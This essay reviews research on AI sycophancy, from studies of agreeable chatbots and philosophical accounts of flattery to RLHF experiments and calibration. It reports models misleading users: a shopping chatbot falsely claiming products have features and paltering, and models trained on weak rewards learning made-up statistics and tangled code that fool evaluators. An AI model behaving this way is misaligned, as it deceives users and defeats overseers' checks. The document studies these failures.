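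In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of all the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Raters can rarely check answers on relationships or spirituality, and may have little to go on except how an answer makes them feel.

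Anthropic used the findings in training later models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's safety tests published in June 2026, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are discouraging to the user. A chatbot that has learned to disagree more often isn't necessarily better at responding to reasons.

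Other companies' reports can be harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update of ChatGPT's default models, has no section on sycophancy. It reports that the larger of the two new models makes about 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on difficult prompts, and it includes tests for emotional reliance. But a model that makes fewer factual errors can still agree with a user who is wrong.

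Most of these measurements rely on one language model to grade another. Meta's researchers checked their grader against three human judges, and it agreed with the majority on 92% of 299 examples, but the judges were the researchers themselves, not users. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measured sycophancy: giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing images with false statements, and having another model judge the answers. They criticized the field because none of the studies they reviewed asked people whether they perceived the answers as sycophantic. Where researchers haven't asked, Batzner and colleagues prefer the term "agreeableness bias".

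The criticism is fair for tests like "Are you sure?", which can't distinguish sycophancy from unreliability. A model may even be right to reconsider a shaky first answer. But asking users wouldn't settle the matter either, because people don't notice flattery when it works. The crowdworkers who chose sycophantic answers to hard misconceptions presumably thought those answers were good. Users' reactions can show whether agreement pleases them, but judging whether it was warranted requires an independent standard.

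Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that an answer is sycophantic if the user has signalled a belief, preference or view of herself, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer a worse guide to what is true. Warmth alone doesn't count, and the answer needn't contain a false statement. A chatbot that wished the user a quick recovery and told her when to take her antibiotics would be sycophantic by this standard, because it would have accepted her premise without question. The standard doesn't cover why the chatbot did so. It might have learned from raters that people like such answers, or picked up the habit in pretraining from text in which polite people let a friend's mistake pass.

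## Whether a sycophantic chatbot is a flatterer

In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes the obsequious person from the flatterer. Both praise everything and never object, but the obsequious person only wants to please, while the flatterer wants money or what money buys.

A chatbot that congratulates the user on her antibiotics seems obsequious rather than flattering, since it has no money to gain. But the company that made it gains when people like it enough to keep using it. Suppose a dress shop's assistant sincerely admires every dress on every customer, and the shop keeps her on because admired customers buy more. She isn't seeking any gain, but the shop is, and it flatters its customers through her. The comparison fits chatbots well if the company trained them on approval to keep its users, but less well if it used ratings as a stand-in for good answers.

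Klenk's criterion doesn't depend on who profits, and pleasing someone counts as an effect, so the obsequious person can manipulate people too. Aristotle's distinction is more useful for deciding whom to blame.

*Flattery* (Eylon and Heyd, 2008) keeps Aristotle's two types of flatterer, compares them to a snake and a dog, and calls only the snake manipulative. On its account, flattery is excessive or misplaced praise meant to win the listener's favour, and it works by passing for an honest compliment. Even a true compliment from a flatterer gives the listener no knowledge, because the flatterer might have said something false if that had been more useful. Eylon and Heyd add that this also holds for a flatterer who is unaware of his own reasons. A chatbot's praise could therefore be worthless as information even if nothing in the chatbot resembles a motive.

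Suppose half of all poems are good, and a critic praises 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Her praise raises the chance that your poem is good from 50% to 82%. If a chatbot praises 95% of poems, whether good or bad, its praise leaves that chance at 50%.

Sycophancy doesn't fit this account of flattery perfectly. Eylon and Heyd think a flatterer has to attribute some merit to the listener, but a chatbot can agree that antibiotics cure colds without complimenting the user. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) separates informational, cognitive and affective sycophancy, which are roughly agreement with someone's facts, judgments and feelings. Flatterers also usually have lower status than the people they flatter. Eylon and Heyd say that teachers and bosses can't normally flatter their students and staff. A chatbot follows users' instructions, but people also consult it as an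 expert, so they have less reason than a king with a courtier to suspect that it agrees with them because of its position.

Plato's idea of flattery is a better fit. In the *Gorgias* it covers any practice that guesses at what people enjoy and ignores what is good for them. His example is pastry cooking. If a cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of children over who understood food, the doctor would starve. The cook needn't realize that anything is wrong with his trade. This is a good argument against training on the approval of people who can't judge an answer, but it doesn't apply to raters who can, such as nurses judging medical answers.

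### Plutarch's test

Deserved praise and flattery can read the same, so the listener needs another way to tell them apart. Plutarch's *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend") recommends looking for a steady character. Plutarch writes that he has no use for a friend who nods whenever he does, because his shadow does that better. If you tell a flatterer that you are giving up public life for some quiet, he says you should have done it long ago, but if you tell him that you are going back into politics, he says that quiet is inglorious.

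This test is easier to run on a chatbot than on a courtier, because a tester can give the chatbot the two versions in separate conversations, with no memory of one in the other. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues studied failed a version of this test when they judged an argument more favourably because the user said she liked it. An ordinary user sees only one answer, and it sounds like a settled opinion.

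The test can also make an honest friend look like a flatterer. A quiet life may suit you this year and politics the next, and a friend who knows your circumstances may rightly approve of both. A fair test therefore changes only what you hope to hear.

Plutarch warns most strongly against the flatterer who doesn't look like one, who is sober and busy and never hangs around the kitchen before dinner. So a chatbot could be a flatterer without showing obvious greed. But Plutarch's concealed flatterer wants something, and a chatbot may not, so its pattern of answers is better evidence than any search for a motive. Plutarch also treats frankness as a sign of a friend, who speaks up about mistakes that someone is actually making and causes pain that does good, like honey on a sore.

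### What agreement does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since succeeded by newer ones. The researchers found that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Some readers have taken this as a relative increase and others as a difference in percentage points.

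The figure of 49 has to mean percentage points. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people who took a clear position approved 39% of the time. The models approved 87% of the time on average, according to the model-by-model figures in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. The gap is 48 points, and the models' rate is more than double the human one. The 49 seems to be the average of this gap and the results on two other collections, 51% and 47%.

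These rates exclude answers that took no clear position, which made up about two thirds of the human answers and 57% to 86% of each model's, depending on the model. Across all answers, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and people about 12%, which is a similar ratio but a smaller gap.

The figure of 51% comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked posts where the community had decided that the poster did, so the human rate of approval was zero by design. Choosing by coin toss would have produced about the same rate of approval as the models' answers. To distinguish flattery from poor judgment, we'd also need to know how often the models condemned posters whom the community had cleared. The other figure, 47%, is the models' average rate of approval for statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts,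 and it has no human comparison.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the Reddit community had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. One quarrel was about a man who revealed his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how sycophantic replies changed average ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with critical ones.

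| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A friendlier tone did not significantly change their judgments of the quarrel. Telling them that an AI had written the reply didn't either, although it made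 them trust the reply less.

However, the live chat compared two biased chatbots. The researchers instructed one to treat whatever the participant had done as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. Both verdicts were fixed before participants told their stories, so by Klenk's criterion both chatbots were indifferent to reasons. The experiment shows that people prefer a chatbot biased in their favor to one biased against them, but not that they prefer flattery to honest advice. No one independently judged the real quarrels either, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm, because there the sycophantic reply moved people away from a considered outside view.

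Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without taking sides, and its title states its main finding.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. The standard model it tested was measurably sycophantic, but people who consulted it made more similar choices on average, and more accurate ones where there was a correct answer. A more sycophantic version weakened this convergence but did not reverse it. The experiment also found little evidence that users' choices or market forces favour more distorting models, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues fear. A knowledgeable adviser can still leave people better informed even if it flatters them a little.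 But quarrels differ from questions with correct answers, because people have more pride at stake and the chatbot is given only one side.

### Training a model to be warm

Training a chatbot to be warm can also make it agree too much. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of a study later published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the chatbot replies in 3,667 exchanges with people rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, without using anyone's ratings.

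The original models had error rates between 4% and 35% on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to 12.1 points when she also expressed an emotion. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points even without a false belief.

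The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. When two models were trained on the same conversations in a cold, terse style, the change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models' shorter answers explained little of the difference.

Agreement can't explain most of the harm, because the warm models made more mistakes even when the user had given no opinion to agree with. Where agreement did increase, nobody had selected for it. It came along with the warmth, like the colour of the balls in Sober's sorting toy. If that also happens in commercial training, some sycophancy is a by-product of a pleasant manner and doesn't have the function of winning approval. This weakens the case for calling such a model a flatterer, but it doesn't excuse a developer who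 knows about the effect and doesn't test for it.

### True evidence, badly chosen

A chatbot can mislead people without praising them or telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with an ideal reasoner who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and does not want to be flattered.

Suppose the user is 60% confident that antibiotics shorten colds. She thinks that 80% of people who took them would recover quickly if they worked, and 40% if they didn't. Antibiotics don't shorten colds, so ten typical cases would include four quick recoveries and six slow ones, which would lower her confidence to about 3%. But a sycophantic chatbot chooses cases that fit what she said, perhaps eight quick recoveries and two slow ones. If she takes them for a fair sample, which is her only mistake, her confidence rises to about 98%, even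 though every case may be real.

The general result concerns many such users, who start from the same evidence $d_0$. Each tells the chatbot a hypothesis $h^*$, and they choose hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think them. The chatbot replies with new evidence $d_1$ of the kind that $h^*$ predicts. The users' average confidence in any hypothesis $h$ is then

$$\sum_{d_1} p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\Big[\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)\Big] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

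The part in brackets is how often the chatbot produces $d_1$. It equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and the average stays the same as before anyone asked. Individual users who stick to their hypotheses become more confident in them, some in one hypothesis and some in its opposite, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think first of something narrower, such as numbers rising by two. Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them further sequences. When these came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and average confidence in their guesses fell by 56.8 points out of 100. With GPT-5.1's default behaviour, 5.9% found it and confidence rose by 5.4 points. The results were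 similar when the researchers told the model to confirm people's guesses, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

Telling the model to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever gave a discovery rate of 11.8%, no worse than the default. The choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the compliments. But the experiment doesn't show that approval training caused the default behaviour. As Batista and Griffiths say, the model may have taken people's guesses as requests for examples that fit, or continued the conversation in the most coherent way. Guesses about a number puzzle are also very different from beliefs that people care about.

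### When encouragement is deserved

Defenders of friendly chatbots can reply that there are often good reasons for warmth. The user with the cold feels miserable, which is a good reason for sympathy. A student who has worked hard and improved deserves to be told so, and if she underrates herself, encouragement corrects a false belief. Encouragement may even help her succeed. If confidence would raise her chance of passing an exam from 50% to 60%, there are good grounds for telling her that she can pass, but not that she will.

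Aristotle describes a virtue between obsequiousness and surliness that has no name. People who have it are pleasant where they can be, but they object when going along would bring someone disgrace or serious harm. He says this virtue resembles friendship but doesn't require affection, so it isn't absurd to ask for something like it from a chatbot.

By Li and colleagues' standard, sympathy becomes sycophancy when it replaces an assessment the user needs. A chatbot can respond to her cold with "I'm sorry you feel so ill" and still tell her that the pills won't work, but "You're smart to get ahead of it" praises her plan, which is bad.

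Tact is a harder case because tactful people also leave things out. For Eylon and Heyd, a tactful person spares someone embarrassment out of respect, while a flatterer uses their vanity. A reader can tactfully ignore the weak third verse of a poem written for a grandmother's birthday. But if the poet asks whether to send it to a magazine, a reader who ignores the verse withholds a reason she asked for. The omission about antibiotics is worse because the person asking is about to act on the answer.

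This suggests a stricter form of Plutarch's test. If only the user's mood changes, a chatbot may change its tone but not its opinion of the plan. If the plan gets worse, the chatbot should stop praising it, even if the user is still just as hopeful. Quarrels are harder to test because the facts come from one side. A tester could rewrite the same events from the other person's point of view and ask again. A chatbot that tells both people they did nothing wrong may occasionally be right, but if it does so in quarrel after quarrel, its support depends little on what happened.

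## Whether approval training loosens a model's claims from what it believes

A chatbot that sides with both parties in the same quarrel may be indifferent to what happened, or it may not know. To tell which, researchers have to compare what the model claims with what it believes, or with whatever functions as belief in a language model. A fair version of Klenk's counterfactual test needs the same comparison.

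### A number for indifference

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues try to turn Frankfurt's idea of speech without concern for truth into a measurement. They take a set of statements and record two things about each: the probability $p$ that the model gives it, and whether the model tells the user that it is true. To estimate $p$, they ask the model directly, in a multiple-choice question, and look at how much probability it puts on "yes" as the start of its reply. The Bullshit Index is then

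$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it calls true, $\mu_0$ its average belief in those it calls false, $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ the share of statements it calls true. The number $r$ is the ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims. The index is close to 0 when the claims follow the beliefs and close to 1 when the two are almost uncorrelated.

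Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it tells the user that the first two are true and the last two are false, then $\mu_1$ is 0.85, $\mu_0$ is 0.15, $\sigma_p$ is about 0.354 and $q$ is 0.5, so $r$ is 0.99. The table gives the index for this and some other patterns of claims.

| What the model tells the user | Correlation $r$ | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
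| yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | undefined | undefined |

The model that answers no, no, yes, yes lies every time, yet it gets the same index as the honest one. Liang and colleagues intend this, since a liar isn't indifferent to truth, and they use the sign of $r$ to tell the two apart. But a liar can be indifferent to reasons, so Klenk's charge may still apply to a model with a low index.

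The index is undefined for a model that says yes to everything, the plainest case of indifference, because the formula needs an average over "false" claims and there are none. This is a minor problem, since it would be natural to give such a model a 1. A model whose belief is 0.9 in half of 100 statements and 0.1 in the other half, and which says no just once, has an index of 0.90. But an honest model asked only about things it believes would also say yes every time, so the index is meaningful only if the statements include some that the model believes and some that it doesn't.

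### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues used the same kind of shopping chatbot as in their work on hindsight, where only the chatbot can see a product's full list of features. In each of 1,200 scenarios, they took the cheapest of three products and wrote three versions of its listing. In one, the product had the feature the customer wanted; in another, it didn't; and in the third, the listing had no information about it. They chose the cheapest product because it was the one the customer would most like to hear was suitable. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF. The table shows how often it told customers that the product had the feature.

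| What the listing said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The claim was false when the product lacked the feature, and unsupported but possibly true when the listing didn't mention it. The older Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the listing didn't mention the feature and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the product lacked it. After training, customers gave more than 80% of answers the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase.

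Liang and colleagues conclude that training mostly made the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about what was in the listing. They compared the model's claims with its answers to the direct question. After training, the model made positive claims much more often, especially where its own estimated probability was low, and the index rose by 0.285.

That is close to the evidence Klenk's test requires, but the estimate of belief is also an answer from the model, and training may have changed that too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. When a listing doesn't give the answer, a yes-or-no question also forces the model to report a belief it may not have. The main result doesn't depend on the estimate, because the researchers put the facts in the model's instructions and so knew what it had been told.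 It still told two in three customers that an unsuitable product was suitable.

The paper's statement that the model became "largely indifferent" to the truth is a little strong, because the model was still 30 percentage points more likely to claim a feature that the product had than one it lacked. Training cut the association between the facts and the model's claims by about half, as measured by Cramér's V, which fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

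The experiment also covers true statements that mislead, which the index can't detect. One customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Option C had the filter and cost \$302. Option B cost \$268, but its listing didn't say whether it had one. Before RLHF, the chatbot recommended C. Afterwards, it recommended B as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement" and called C great too but more expensive, without mentioning that C had the filter. Liang and colleagues call this paltering. It was associated with a loss to the customer of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after, on the hindsight experiment's scale, where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1. Paltering of this kind is closer to Klenk's complaint than outright falsehood is, because the chatbot had a good reason to give the customer for choosing C and left it out.

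Paltering is hard to identify, however. An AI judge labelled the answers for paltering, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. The researchers also asked people to label 30 scenarios, with ten people on each question, and those people hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18 for the four labels. The AI judge matched the majority on 70% to 90% of the cases, but a majority doesn't mean much when individuals disagree this much. A further 300 people saw the judge's reasoning first and mostly accepted it, which may only show that it was persuasive. The table of claims is more reliable, because it's much easier to decide whether a chatbot said that a television has 8K resolution than whether it used weasel words.

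### Who supplied the ratings

The RLHF models came from the hindsight experiment, in which Liang and colleagues used a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, in place of human raters. It talked to the chatbot in each of two shops and picked the more satisfactory service. To check its choices, the researchers gave ten of the scenarios to people, 30 per scenario, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 tries.

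It matters more that the simulated customer couldn't check anything. It was supposed to give a 5 for accurate information and a 1 for misleading information, but it gave mostly fives to a chatbot that was misleading it. So $q$, in the earlier formula for raters who sometimes catch an error, was close to zero.

Stronger optimization seems to have worsened customers' outcomes. The average outcome was −0.51 when Llama-2-7B learned from a fixed set of comparisons, and −0.71 when it learned from a reward model's scores of new answers it wrote during training. Customers' satisfaction was near the maximum in both cases.

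The starting models were probably Meta's chat versions, which had been through ordinary preference training, since their sample answers sound like those of a polite assistant. If so, the "before" column already reflects one company's usual approval training, and the "after" column adds a round aimed only at the immediate satisfaction of customers who couldn't see the goods. Liang and colleagues report that with this added round the four kinds of bullshit increased by 27% to 58% in the shopping scenarios, but by only 8% to 10% in a wider set of scenarios with other assistants and 4% to 10% on political questions.

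Liang and colleagues also calculated the index for two larger commercial models, and got 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, both near the maximum of 1. These figures are hard to interpret, partly because there are no scores from before approval training to compare them with. The researchers also used only scenarios with a known drawback, such as an investment fund with high risks, which an honest assistant should always disclose. A perfectly honest model would say yes every time, so its index would be undefined, and a model that was honest nearly every time could easily score close to 1. The correlations printed beside the scores are also all ten times too large to fit the formula, presumably because of a misplaced decimal point.

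Some of the scenarios also include an instruction to act as a salesperson, such as one "trying to sell a red car" whose engine misfires. A model that then talks about the colour may be following instructions. In a related test, the researchers told models to serve both the user and an institution with conflicting interests, and unverified claims rose by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer or business can evidently get a good deal of bullshit from a model through instructions alone.

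### Convincing people without being right

The other experiment that comes close to measuring indifference used human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training makes a model better at a task or only better at seeming to be. They compared how often the model's answers were correct with how often people thought they were, but didn't estimate the model's beliefs.

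In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than anyone can read carefully in that time. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

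For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for programs, so they used an automatic check designed to be about as easy to satisfy as a hurried evaluator. It rewarded a program for passing the two easiest of the benchmark's tests, because their evaluators typically tried only two or three simple ones.

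Training hardly changed how often the models were correct. The table shows what happened to the evaluators, who judged 250 questions for each task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
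| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

To keep the comparison fair, the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first reading condition, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They put in no less effort with the trained model, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

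Wen and colleagues then looked at how the trained models did it. Before training, the reading model invented evidence that was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it stuck to one answer and supported it with made-up statistics, selected quotations or reasoning with one faulty step. The programming model learned to avoid the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. It also wrote tangled code that evaluators couldn't follow, so they had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its evaluator found an error on the first try.

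In an appendix, the researchers repeated the training but rewarded the models for choosing the right answer or passing all the tests. The models were correct more often, and their wrong answers fooled evaluators far less often than after the original training. Programmers' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked. On the reading task, though, people often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure, because nothing had rewarded the model for explaining itself well. These results support the view that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading tactics. They also mean that rewarding correct answers needn't teach a model to reveal its reasons.

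It is unclear whether the trained models represented their wrong answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to find out with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but theirs did little better than guessing on the approval-trained programming model. That model may not have represented its programs as faulty, or the probe may have measured the wrong thing. Without an estimate of what the model believed, the experiment shows that training can make errors more convincing, but not that the model became indifferent to its own beliefs.

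### What the models were able to read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the reading result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the experiment's code and found that the reward model was never given the passage. Its input was the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The model being trained was given only the opening of the passage, less than a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it rated about 87% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to settle the question.

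A model in this position can only guess. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and then argued for it. This is a nearly pure case of bullshit, but the experimenters had left the model no alternative, so we can learn little from it about models that can find the answer.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was intentional, since real evaluators can't read long passages either. This is a fair defence for the reward model, which represents evaluators with little time. It is a weaker defence for the model in training, because a developer who wanted a chatbot to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document. The original paper also presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't mention the cuts.

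Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena condition. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and marked for the reward model which quotations were genuine. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So access to the text explains most of the gain, but the choice of model or prompt must also explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

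This damages only part of the paper. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three conditions. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. They didn't test whether this mattered. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on the judgments of hired annotators.

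Their result counts against a more sweeping claim in *The Polite Liar* (2025), which argues that RLHF rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. The paper says this creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the training pushes the model towards the truth. That is nearly right for the simulated shopper, who could see only the prices, and for a reward model that hasn't read the story. It's wrong for the corrected experiment, in which a reward model could compare arguments with the text and the trained model became much more accurate.

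The remaining errors could still be harder to spot despite the higher accuracy, and Chandna and colleagues didn't have people evaluate the new answers. If evaluators accepted wrong answers at the rates in Wen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena condition (46.7% before training and 70.2% after), the rise in accuracy from 49% to 72% would reduce the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted from about 24% to 20%. People would be misled less often overall, but they would be much less likely to notice when an answer was wrong.

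## Confident answers and the trust people place in testimony

People who accept an answer without checking it are often being reasonable. Suppose a pharmacist tells the user with the cold that antibiotics won't help. She can decide not to take them without hearing why, and nobody would say the pharmacist manipulated her. Klenk uses testimony as a counterexample to the view that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. People often take a statement at face value once they consider its source credible, and he thinks this is unlikely to be manipulation.

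It is less obvious why the pharmacist passes Klenk's own test, since she meant to influence the user and gave her no facts about colds. Philosophers of testimony offer some explanations. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this assurance is itself a reason to believe it. Paul Faulkner's *Knowledge on Trust* (2011) emphasizes that the listener depends on the speaker and expects her to be truthful because of it. Elizabeth Fricker is warier, and argues in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that listeners should stay alert for signs that a speaker is insincere or doesn't know the subject. On all three views, a bare "don't take them" can reveal a reason, because this pharmacist's saying it counts in favour of believing it.

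A chatbot can't give its word in Moran's sense, because it can't answer for what it says. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, makes this point about AI systems that do analysts' work. The person who signs the report, not the model, faces the consequences of a mistake. Fricker's account fits chatbots better, since people can look for signs of competence in a machine too. How sure an answer sounds is one of the few signs available in a chat window, but raters notice it as well, so approval training can change it.

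### When confidence is informative

A speaker's confidence is a good guide if it matches how often she is right. This match is called calibration. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 90 of them. If it rains on only 70, she is overconfident by 20 points. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports calibration on medical exam questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence.

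To measure calibration with a single number, researchers often sort a model's answers into $M$ groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|.$$

Here $n_m$ of the $N$ answers are in group $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. Suppose a chatbot is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confident in each of another 40, of which 24 are right. It is 15 points too confident in the 60 answers and calibrated on the 40, so its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

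A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

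Approval training can make a confident tone less informative without making the chatbot less accurate. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A confident answer is then right 86% of the time. Now suppose raters choose the more confident version of an answer in 60% of comparisons, whether or not the answer is right. Training to the optimum with $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies the odds of a confident tone by 7.6. The chatbot now sounds confident in 97% of its right answers and 76% of its wrong ones, so a confident answer is right only 75% of the time.

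### Do raters like confidence?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the quality of AI answers and another mark the errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality scores most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The researchers then instructed the models to sound either authoritative or cautious, without telling the crowdworkers, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answers were assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

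Ratings of assertiveness and quality were correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may simply come across as assertive. Their evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness is also preliminary. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but the models differed in other ways too.

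An experiment on reward models gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of existing answers, adding a random confidence score from 0 to 3 to one copy and from 7 to 10 to the other. Reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the answer was the worse of its original pair. The copies were otherwise identical, so answer quality can't explain the difference. The researchers also found that models' confidence scores were much more uniformly high after preference training than before it.

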